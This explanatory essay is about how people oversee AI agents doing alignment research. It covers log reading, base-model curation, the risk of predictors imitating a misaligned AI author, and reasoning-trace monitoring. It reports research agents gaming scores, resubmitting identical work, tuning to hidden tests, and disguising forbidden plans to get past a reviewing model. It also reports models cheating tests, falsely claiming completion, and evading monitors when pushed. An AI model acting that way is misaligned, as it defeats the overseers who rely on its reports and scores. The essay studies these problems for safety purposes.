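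Output oversight is easiest when people can judge the result by a score. Carlsmith calls such research "number go up". In what he calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well conducted and how to interpret it. In conceptual research they can do little except think about the argument, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Information about the process becomes more valuable as people can judge less of the work by a score.

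An agent's log sometimes matters even when there is a score. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless methods, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking successful by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A researcher who reads only about the successful test can't tell that there were 19 others, but she could count them in the log.

### How much there is to read

She can use the log for process oversight only if she, or something she trusts, reads it. The agents that beat two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision worked for a combined 800 hours. As a rough assumption, suppose each agent added 10,000 words an hour to its log, including its reasoning, commands and the computer's output. Suppose also that the agents' final report has 10,000 words and a chat has 20 answers of 400 words each. The Loom session is the earlier example with 100 branch points and eight paragraphs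 at each. The reading times below assume 250 words a minute.

| Material | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Loom session, including rejected paragraphs | 60,000 | 4 hours |
| Chat | 8,000 | 32 minutes |
| Agents' final report | 10,000 | 40 minutes |
| Agents' full logs | 8 million | 533 hours |

At the assumed writing speed, reading all the agents' logs would take one person more than 13 working weeks. It would take 107 hours if the agents wrote 2,000 words an hour, and more than a year if they wrote 50,000. Six people reading without a break could just keep up with nine agents running at the assumed speed.

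The comparison is unfair to the agents in some ways. They produced a method with a measured score, while the Loom session produces a document of about 7,500 words that nobody has tested. Much of a log is also repetitive computer output that a reader can skip. In practice, she would read only part of the log, and what she found would depend on how she chose it.

If she spends four hours reading passages picked at random, she covers 0.75 percent of the logs. If one bad step ruined the result, she has less than a one in a hundred chance of reading it. If the agents made the same kind of mistake in 200 separate places, she has a 78 percent chance of reading at least one of them. Random checks are therefore much more likely to find a repeated mistake than a single disastrous decision. She can do better by starting from the final figure and reading only the code that produced it, although she would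 then miss the experiments the agents abandoned.

She could also have another model read everything and pass on whatever looks suspicious. Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research continue while they evaluate it, and intervene only when they find a problem, so oversight wouldn't have to slow the work down. But, as with OpenAI's assisted evaluation, the checking model may miss the same mistakes as the models it checks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives shared weights as one reason research agents' errors may be correlated.

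Another kind of process oversight requires no log. Suppose people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. Carlsmith proposes training a model on the first level and testing it on the second, as evidence of how it would do on the third. The Princeton study did something similar for research by giving agents questions that the reviewers had already worked on. This approach fails if a model deliberately behaves well on problems people can check and badly on the others.

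### Whether the person is the only one steering

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus wrote that a person working with a base model can see every step and is also in control, because "the human is the only one steering". They argued that an agent has its own preferences, hidden inside the network, which can influence the work without anyone noticing, while a base model won't choose a less accurate prediction to push the text towards a goal.

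One reader thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the combined system she has become part of. The person who replied in the comments agreed that this was important, asked whether it was a bigger problem for cyborgs than for other systems that involve a person, and said that the whole point of the project was to work out how to keep the person fully in control. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the project had not yet achieved that control.

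Commenters in the same discussion considered what losing control would look like. The person might be in charge, or the machine, or the result might be somewhere in between, and the objector thought only the first was likely to be safe enough. Another commenter expected a goal to emerge from the combination that wasn't really present in either part. For example, a researcher who slightly prefers surprising ideas selects a surprising paragraph. The document now contains surprising ideas, so the model continues it with stranger ones, and she selects among those. After an hour, the work may have become a search for strangeness, although she never decided on that and the model has no such preference.

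A reader who was enthusiastic about the project agreed that the claim about steering contained an important truth, but called it false if stated unconditionally. The model also steers between the person's choices. It determines which considerations come up in a paragraph, and the characters it writes may pursue goals. The person can reject a paragraph, but she may never learn about a line of argument missing from all eight.

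In one of janus's stories, a GPT-3 character described a "Loom of Time". janus branched the story and influenced another character to ask about it, and one of the later branches contained an operating manual for the device. janus was sure the manual couldn't have appeared without all the earlier selections, and felt that it expressed an idea that had already been forming. But janus hadn't chosen or expected a manual. The selections had only ensured that the story would reveal something resembling the problem janus was thinking about. The text also influenced janus, who then built a real program and called it Loom.

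Immersion makes this influence harder to notice. When the reader said he could no longer tell his own thoughts from the generated text, janus replied that this was familiar, and that janus had deliberately designed interfaces to encourage it because a good interface should be invisible. Such an interface is pleasant to use, but a researcher who no longer knows whether an idea was hers can't scrutinize it as she would someone else's. Another reader felt more like themselves when writing with an AI. That may well be true, but feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. METR's programmers similarly felt faster when they were slower.

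Showing several continuations at once breaks some of the immersion. janus also responded to the concern about immersion in *Cyborgism*, arguing that people who work this closely with a model make the best overseers because they notice when it departs from its normal behaviour. janus's own record partly supports this, since janus noticed mode collapse early but was wrong about its cause.

Loom lets a person make the final decision on every paragraph, which gives her more control than she has over an agent's individual steps. She is the only one steering deliberately, as long as nothing in the text is pursuing its own goal.

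### Whose work a base model predicts

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain why that condition might fail. For most of their argument, they assume that a model only predicts. They then ask what it would predict if someone requested very good alignment research.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which text gets from the world into the training data. The model treats the words in a prompt as having appeared on the camera and predicts what would appear next to them. A user can therefore specify what a document looks like but not that it is correct.

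Hubinger and colleagues prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that there is no single solution. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model generated text saying that the report would present a full solution. This output was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, which may be quite different from the model's best attempt at solving it.

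The better the research a user asks for, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI author. Chess changed in a similar way. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. If the AI author is misaligned, it may have published a false solution to manipulate its readers.

Suppose a model assigns a one in a million chance to people publishing a convincing full solution to alignment this year, and a one in 200,000 chance to a hidden misaligned AI publishing something that looks like one. If a person writes a prompt in which such a solution exists, the misaligned AI is five times as likely as people to be its author, a probability of 83 percent. A request for an ordinary good paper doesn't have this effect, because people publish those all the time.

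A model that writes what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous without being superhuman. If a human researcher did her best to write exactly what such a superintelligence would write, nobody should trust her advice, even though she is only human. This can happen even if no misaligned AIs exist yet, because the model only has to assign some probability to their existence, and a sufficiently improbable prompt will raise that probability.

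Asking for research from the future makes the problem worse, because the future probably contains more powerful AIs. Asking for research from the present doesn't remove the problem, since a full solution appearing today would also need a strange explanation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around the problem, the method is safe only if misaligned AIs were unlikely to appear anyway, so it does nothing to make the world safer.

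They mainly suggested having the model predict people doing research in a world without advanced AI. They considered careful prompting of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level, or slightly better, work out of a language model. Prediction is a simple objective, and they thought training for it was relatively unlikely to produce an agent that deceives its developers. So they broadly agreed with Kees and janus that predictors have a safety advantage, but only if users limit what they ask for.

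Most of what janus did stays within those limits. When janus had the model imitate a known alignment researcher one paragraph at a time, a person could easily have written each paragraph. But curation can push a document beyond those limits. If a user selects a sequence of ten good paragraphs that the model alone would produce once in ten trillion attempts, the document may no longer look like the work of an ordinary human author, and the model will continue it accordingly.

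A person can also check the model's own text for clues about what kind of author it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write an essay on the future of AI, and the essay ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author's name at the beginning instead, the model gave "Sophia". They acknowledged that tuning may have encouraged this model to call itself an AI. They also expected the problem to grow as more AI-written text entered the training data.

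Tuned models have this problem too. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many of them might also be predictors, and considered it highly unsafe to ask a predictor for text as an AI system would write it. A chat assistant is set up to produce such text. By their argument, asking an assistant for a breakthrough may be more dangerous than having a base model imitate a human colleague.

All of this is theoretical. The examples show models guessing who wrote a text, which is very different from a model imitating a misaligned AI's research. But a Loom user can read every word without seeing which author the model is imitating, so a manipulative argument could pass all her checks if each paragraph looked reasonable by itself.

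### What reasoning traces add

Agents now usually run on models that write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can show why an agent did something. Suppose the agent studying false statements removes a fifth of them as ambiguous. The log records the same command whether the agent was cleaning its data or biasing the result, but the trace might show that it looked at the results first and removed the statements that didn't fit the pattern.

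A trace provides the kind of evidence people usually have about a colleague, which helps them judge whether the agent is trying to do good work. It is also much easier to read than the network's internal activity. But the model writes the trace, and the trace can leave things out. Hubinger and colleagues add that if a model is a predictor, people can trust its written reasoning only if they can trust whoever it is imitating.

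Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that described traces as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI has also said that this monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that traces were less reliable for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack, OpenAI called this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in a more detailed report.

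The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded. These tests are better evidence of what Astra can do when asked than of what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall and more likely to stay within the limits people set.

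The change in the traces makes one piece of evidence for that judgement harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra could have misbehaved less, or the monitor could have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's incidents and only 45 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's separate alignment tests also favoured Astra, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

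OpenAI monitors Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, both in its own use and whenever outside customers use the model with tools. It concluded that people also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on the trace. A person can learn a lot from actions when the misbehaviour is obvious, such as breaking into a computer. They can learn less from actions in research, where a dishonest choice of data can look the same in the log as an honest one.

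Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which text passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so that the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several outside AI safety experts worried most that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

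## Undetected errors in research done by agents

A readable reasoning trace helps people catch a misbehaving agent, but it helps much less if the agent has made an honest mistake that its reviewers would also make. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that such mistakes could lead a developer to release a dangerous system, even if none of the research agents had tried to deceive anyone.

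### Assessing each new model

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine draws on several earlier ones, including Leike's from 2022. Developers build agents that can run alignment experiments, and the developers confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people study the next, slightly more capable model. If that model seems safe, it helps study its successor. People hand over more of the work each time, and the main responsibility once agents are better than people at every relevant task.

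Each release depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, given all the evidence. It may be a long report or one person's judgement. Developers need it to show a low risk and to be calibrated, so that out of 100 models assessed as 99 percent likely to be safe, about 99 are. If the new model will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model that follows.

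Small risks add up over repeated releases. If each assessment had an independent 2 percent chance of approving a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18 percent.

The plan could also fail because the first agents were already scheming and sabotaged the research, or because nobody found a way to align the next model, though in that case the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on research that looks successful but contains serious errors. They assume the agents aren't scheming but allow for isolated misbehaviour, such as gaming a test.

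### Tasks on which human judgement fails

Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Others are fuzzy, meaning that the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people's judgement is also systematically flawed.

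Research has always included tasks where errors are hard to detect. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the error because later experiments could expose it. Researchers correct errors less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the most direct test of whether a powerful model is safe is to release it where it could do serious harm.

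Carlsmith is more encouraged by the history of science. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that people have a pretty good record of evaluating normal science, and that much experimental alignment research resembles it. Both views may be right, since people can judge an experiment well and still misjudge what it implies about a model that doesn't exist yet.

An overall safety assessment requires that kind of judgement. Researchers can test whether a model answers honestly in an evaluation, or train a small model to deceive and study how it behaves. Somebody then has to decide how much to infer from the result about a more capable model in the real world, and combine many such results, which often share assumptions.

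People now make most of these judgements, but agents already make smaller ones in tasks that look clear-cut. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Later, agents might also invent the measures of success, and people would review the results much as a funding body reviews work it has paid for. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that used it.

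### Sound studies and a wrong conclusion

An assessment can be wrong because one of the studies behind it is wrong, or because someone combined the studies badly even though the stated uncertainty of each was correct.

Suppose five studies look for signs of scheming in a new model and find none, and each had a 0.2 probability of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five would miss a scheming model is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If their errors all have the same cause, such as a wrong assumption about how scheming would appear, the probability is still 0.2.

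Whether the studies' errors are independent makes a large difference to the decision. Suppose the developer began with a 10 percent estimate that the model was scheming, and each study has a 20 percent chance of missing scheming and never raises a false alarm. After five clean results, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 28,000 if the studies are independent, but only to about 1 in 46 if they share a blind spot and all miss together. Readers may not be able to tell from the five reports which case applies, because the 20 percent figure in each report is correct either way.

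If there is a 10 percent chance that the five studies share a blind spot, the probability that all five miss a scheming model is about 0.02, more than 60 times what it would be if the studies were independent. Another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly lower that probability.

Studies can share errors because they rely on the same theory, and Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how agents behave. Studies can also share errors because the same agents wrote them or because their reviewers have the same biases. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others can't be found by comparing studies two at a time. For example, three studies might have four equally likely outcomes: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each study is wrong half the time and any two are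 both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth of the time if they were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a map can include only links that somebody has thought of. A commenter on *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* compared this limitation to a problem with the formula that analysts used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The analysts had estimated the formula's correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model looked correct, and nobody involved had a reason to question where the data came from, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

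A developer could instead rely on a few key papers, which would have fewer links between them. But if an agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

People's research contains errors too, so the argument needs some reason to expect worse from agents. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

Errors in research done by agents can go undetected partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes nine tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the rest, 28 remain. The work has far fewer errors, but reviewers catch only 8 of the 28, or 29 percent, instead of 80 percent.

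In this example, training greatly improves the work. Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that agents' research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. That is possible, but it also depends on how many errors the agents make before review, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that someone is testing it. A reviewer who notices this can easily fix it, but reviewers may not think to check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook, so an agent might give away a test in ways that are much harder to see.

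Copies of one model share weights and training, so they may be more likely than a group of people to make the same mistakes. In both of Anthropic's agent studies, the agents drifted towards the same few methods, which makes it more plausible that they also make similar errors.

Agents also produce far more research. More evidence means more possible links between its parts, and reviewers who have to read it quickly will miss more.

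Finally, a method for aligning a system far beyond human ability may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Anthropic warned of a similar problem, an "alien science", after its weak-to-strong study. Its researchers could still work out what the agents had done and why, so this concern applies to future agents, while the volume of work is already a problem.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations as evidence that current models produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These results show that models sometimes misrepresent their work when they are stuck, which happens often in research. They don't measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary research, because on an impossible task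 the only honest outcome is to report failure. The errors are also easy to catch, since every claim of success on an impossible task is false.

### What the logs of three runs revealed

In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its own research runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on one problem, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred results. A program scored each submission on a hidden test and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's submissions.

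The team found the logs hard to interpret, so it added check-ins. It copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model scored, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. The team acknowledged that an agent could lie at a check-in, but several answers were very frank.

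In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the missing parts of a bundle. Scores rose steadily. The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the check-ins led the team to three lapses that the researcher had missed:

- One agent stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor.
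- Another dismissed the public test as uninformative and tuned its work directly to the scores from the hidden one.
- Another decided that the hidden scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

None of this spoiled the run as a whole, but it is worrying that a well-informed researcher missed it on a task with a clear score. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI tool to search the logs for what they expect to find.

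In the most successful run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further training. Their submissions reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them. The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they couldn't raise their score any further. A rerun with one fewer agent had a similar result.

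Even here, the team struggled to verify the work, because the agents' descriptions became steadily harder to understand. The title of one late submission included "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

The last run was the most open-ended and went badly. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions through conversations with it. Language models judged the drafts, and the same content could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents worked this out almost at once and began resubmitting identical drafts. This could help because one lucky score could move an agent up the leaderboard. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

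The team asked the agents to try something new, changed how the program weighted the scores, and gave them a draft by a human researcher to build on. After each intervention, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. They kept putting the team's original instruction to maximise the score ahead of the later ones.

A rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had the same problem. In both runs, agents also noticed that part of Inspect, a framework for testing models, had a Claude model hard-coded. Without anyone suggesting it, they then calculated the share of changes to Inspect that Claude had written and made this their main evidence. Someone who treated the two runs as independent would think one confirmed the other, but the agreement may only show that related models look in the same places.

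The researcher was also wrong to dismiss the entire rerun as worthless. One agent collected and analysed data from the Alignment Forum after a restart had cleared its memory of the session. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

The team chose these three runs as illustrations, so the runs can't show how often agents behave this way. The team also noted that fixing the blog post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the agents to cheat. The runs are good evidence that an informed researcher can judge agents' actions too generously or too harshly, but weaker evidence about the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. These agents often described their tricks openly when asked, whereas an agent that sincerely held a mistaken belief wouldn't know it had an error to report.

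### Limiting agents to measurable faults

An obvious response is to give agents only research that a program can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reply to Bowkis and colleagues in this way in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of their study of ten faults. They accept that agents can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, but consider their own tasks comparatively safe because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. In the first version, they had written that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides this. The revision drops that phrase and removes the word "reliably" from the title.

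The softer wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. Before accepting each one, the team inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. If 10 of a benchmark's 200 questions were faulty, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about one time in four. Checking a sample also can't establish whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that they didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

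If agents are limited in this way, people still have to decide what a good score implies about safety. One reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, who tests AI systems that control physical machines, thought engineers could make part of that decision measurable by listing the situations that matter and counting how many the tests covered. The reader conceded that this wouldn't show whether a test was relevant to alignment or help combine correlated results.

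Agents can also game a score, and Anthropic caught two doing so in the weak-to-strong study. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the student always choose that answer without using the teacher. On a coding task, the student was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but the other agent ran the code to find out.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, as the Arcadia agents had done. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the methods that the study reported came from these attempts. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also made the final decision about each suspected case, so the 2.4 percent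 excludes any cheating that the model fails to recognise.

### New datasets and readable records

Anthropic advises anyone who automates research to test the results on datasets the agents haven't seen, and to let agents work with several subjects from the start. This catches methods that exploit a quirk of one dataset. Testing on new datasets works only if the agents can't tune their work to them. In Arcadia's run on made-up associations, an agent could do this because the program kept returning scores from the hidden test. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents' access to the final benchmark and gave them no scores from it.

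A new dataset can also have the same flaw as the old one. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues' unseen benchmark used other text-adventure games from a collection already used to score the agents. If the games in that collection represent power seeking badly, both scores will be misleading in the same direction. The study's conversational audits are a more independent check, although a Claude model both played the user and judged the replies. No existing dataset shows how a future model will behave when it has real power.

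Other remedies are meant to make the work easier to read. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method before it saw any results, then locked the description so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the outcome. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed significantly. This should also help with the jargon that Arcadia's researchers struggled to understand. Chen and colleagues suggest going further by training agents so that their reasoning and results show more faithfully what they are doing.

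A clear record helps only if a reader would recognise the error in it. Developers also risk rewarding whatever reviewers find clear, which is another way of training for approval. A better test of clarity is whether it helps people find mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could measure this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

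One commenter on *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* had been building a tool for reviewing agents' work. Each project would state its hypothesis in advance and be repeatable with one click. The tool would also show which projects used the same dataset, so that a reviewer who found a fault in the data would know which results to doubt. The commenter hadn't yet made a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

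Another commenter thought wasted effort was a greater danger than false confidence. People know that agents produce some bad work, so they will trust all of it less, and millions of papers by agents may change minds only as much as thousands by people. This distrust seems likely among readers with nothing at stake, but a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to believe a favourable assessment of it.

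Being more skeptical of every study doesn't correct for shared errors either. Suppose a cautious reader doubles each of the five studies' chances of missing a scheming model, from 0.2 to 0.4, but still treats the studies as independent. She gets a probability of about 0.01 that all five miss it. If the studies share a blind spot, the correct figure is 0.2, about 20 times as high.

### Training agents for work that people can't judge

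Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to become reliable at fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Training agents on human ratings of those tasks won't make them reliable, because people would sometimes reward the wrong answer. They consider two alternatives, generalisation and scalable oversight.

Developers can train an agent on a task they can score and hope the skill generalises to a related, harder task that they can't. For example, they might want an agent to design experiments that test whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, which requires some understanding of what makes models behave honestly. But if those evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict misleading results. Developers also can't measure how well the skill has generalised, because that would require them to judge the harder task.

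Models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that skills carry over to tasks people are bad at judging, because people can recognise good writing and train models on it directly.

With scalable oversight, people divide a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two models argue about a claim, and a person may only have to judge the one step that decides the disagreement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith leaves open how far such techniques can go. Some of the smaller questions may still be very hard, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to a new commercial one. Dividing the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established that this holds for alignment research.

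Putting the answers back together is also difficult, because debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another. A person could correctly judge that each of the five studies has a 0.2 chance of a miss, then multiply those chances and get 0.00032. If the studies always miss together, the right answer is 0.2.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on problems that experts can judge and other people can't, to see whether the methods help the non-experts reach the experts' answer. Researchers could also use projects completed after a model's training data ends, much as the Princeton team used unpublished papers. These tests could expose a bad method, but they couldn't show that a good one will keep working once no expert knows the answer.

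The paper also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them, and the score would measure how well it did. People would have less to read and fewer connections between studies to work out. But if the original studies shared an error, an accurate condensation would probably preserve it.

### Research written with a base model

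Bowkis and colleagues write about agents, not people steering base models, so we can only infer how far their five reasons apply to a document that someone has curated in Loom.

Optimisation for approval applies here because the researcher keeps the paragraphs that persuade her. Suppose 30 percent of a base model's paragraphs on some subject are sound, and she finds half of the sound paragraphs and a tenth of the unsound ones convincing. If she keeps only convincing paragraphs, about 32 percent of the finished document will be unsound. This is much better than the model's own 70 percent, but she has already missed the errors that remain, so she is unlikely to find them by rereading the document.

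When a researcher steers a base model, her choices usually leave the model unchanged, so their effect stays within one document. A colleague with different blind spots may find errors that she missed. Errors are harder for a colleague to find when the model was trained on many people's ratings, because those that remain are likely to be ones that most people overlook.

Arguments can also share errors. If one researcher uses one base model to write five arguments for the same conclusion, all five come from the same weights and have been checked by the same person. Base models produce more varied text, but five differently worded arguments can still depend on the same false assumption.

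A base model imitates human writing, so it may make fewer mistakes that no person would make, though it still makes some, as when GPT-3 put a mobile phone in Victorian England. The volume of text is hardly a problem, because a person steering the model produces about 7,500 words in four hours of reading. That person is also unlikely to keep a paragraph they can't follow, but they may follow every paragraph and miss that the argument as a whole fails.

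Loom's slow pace limits how much unchecked work can pile up. But an agent can run an experiment that proves a persuasive argument wrong, while a Loom user has only her own judgement until somebody tests the idea. If she has an agent test it, she also has to watch for the agent's mistakes.
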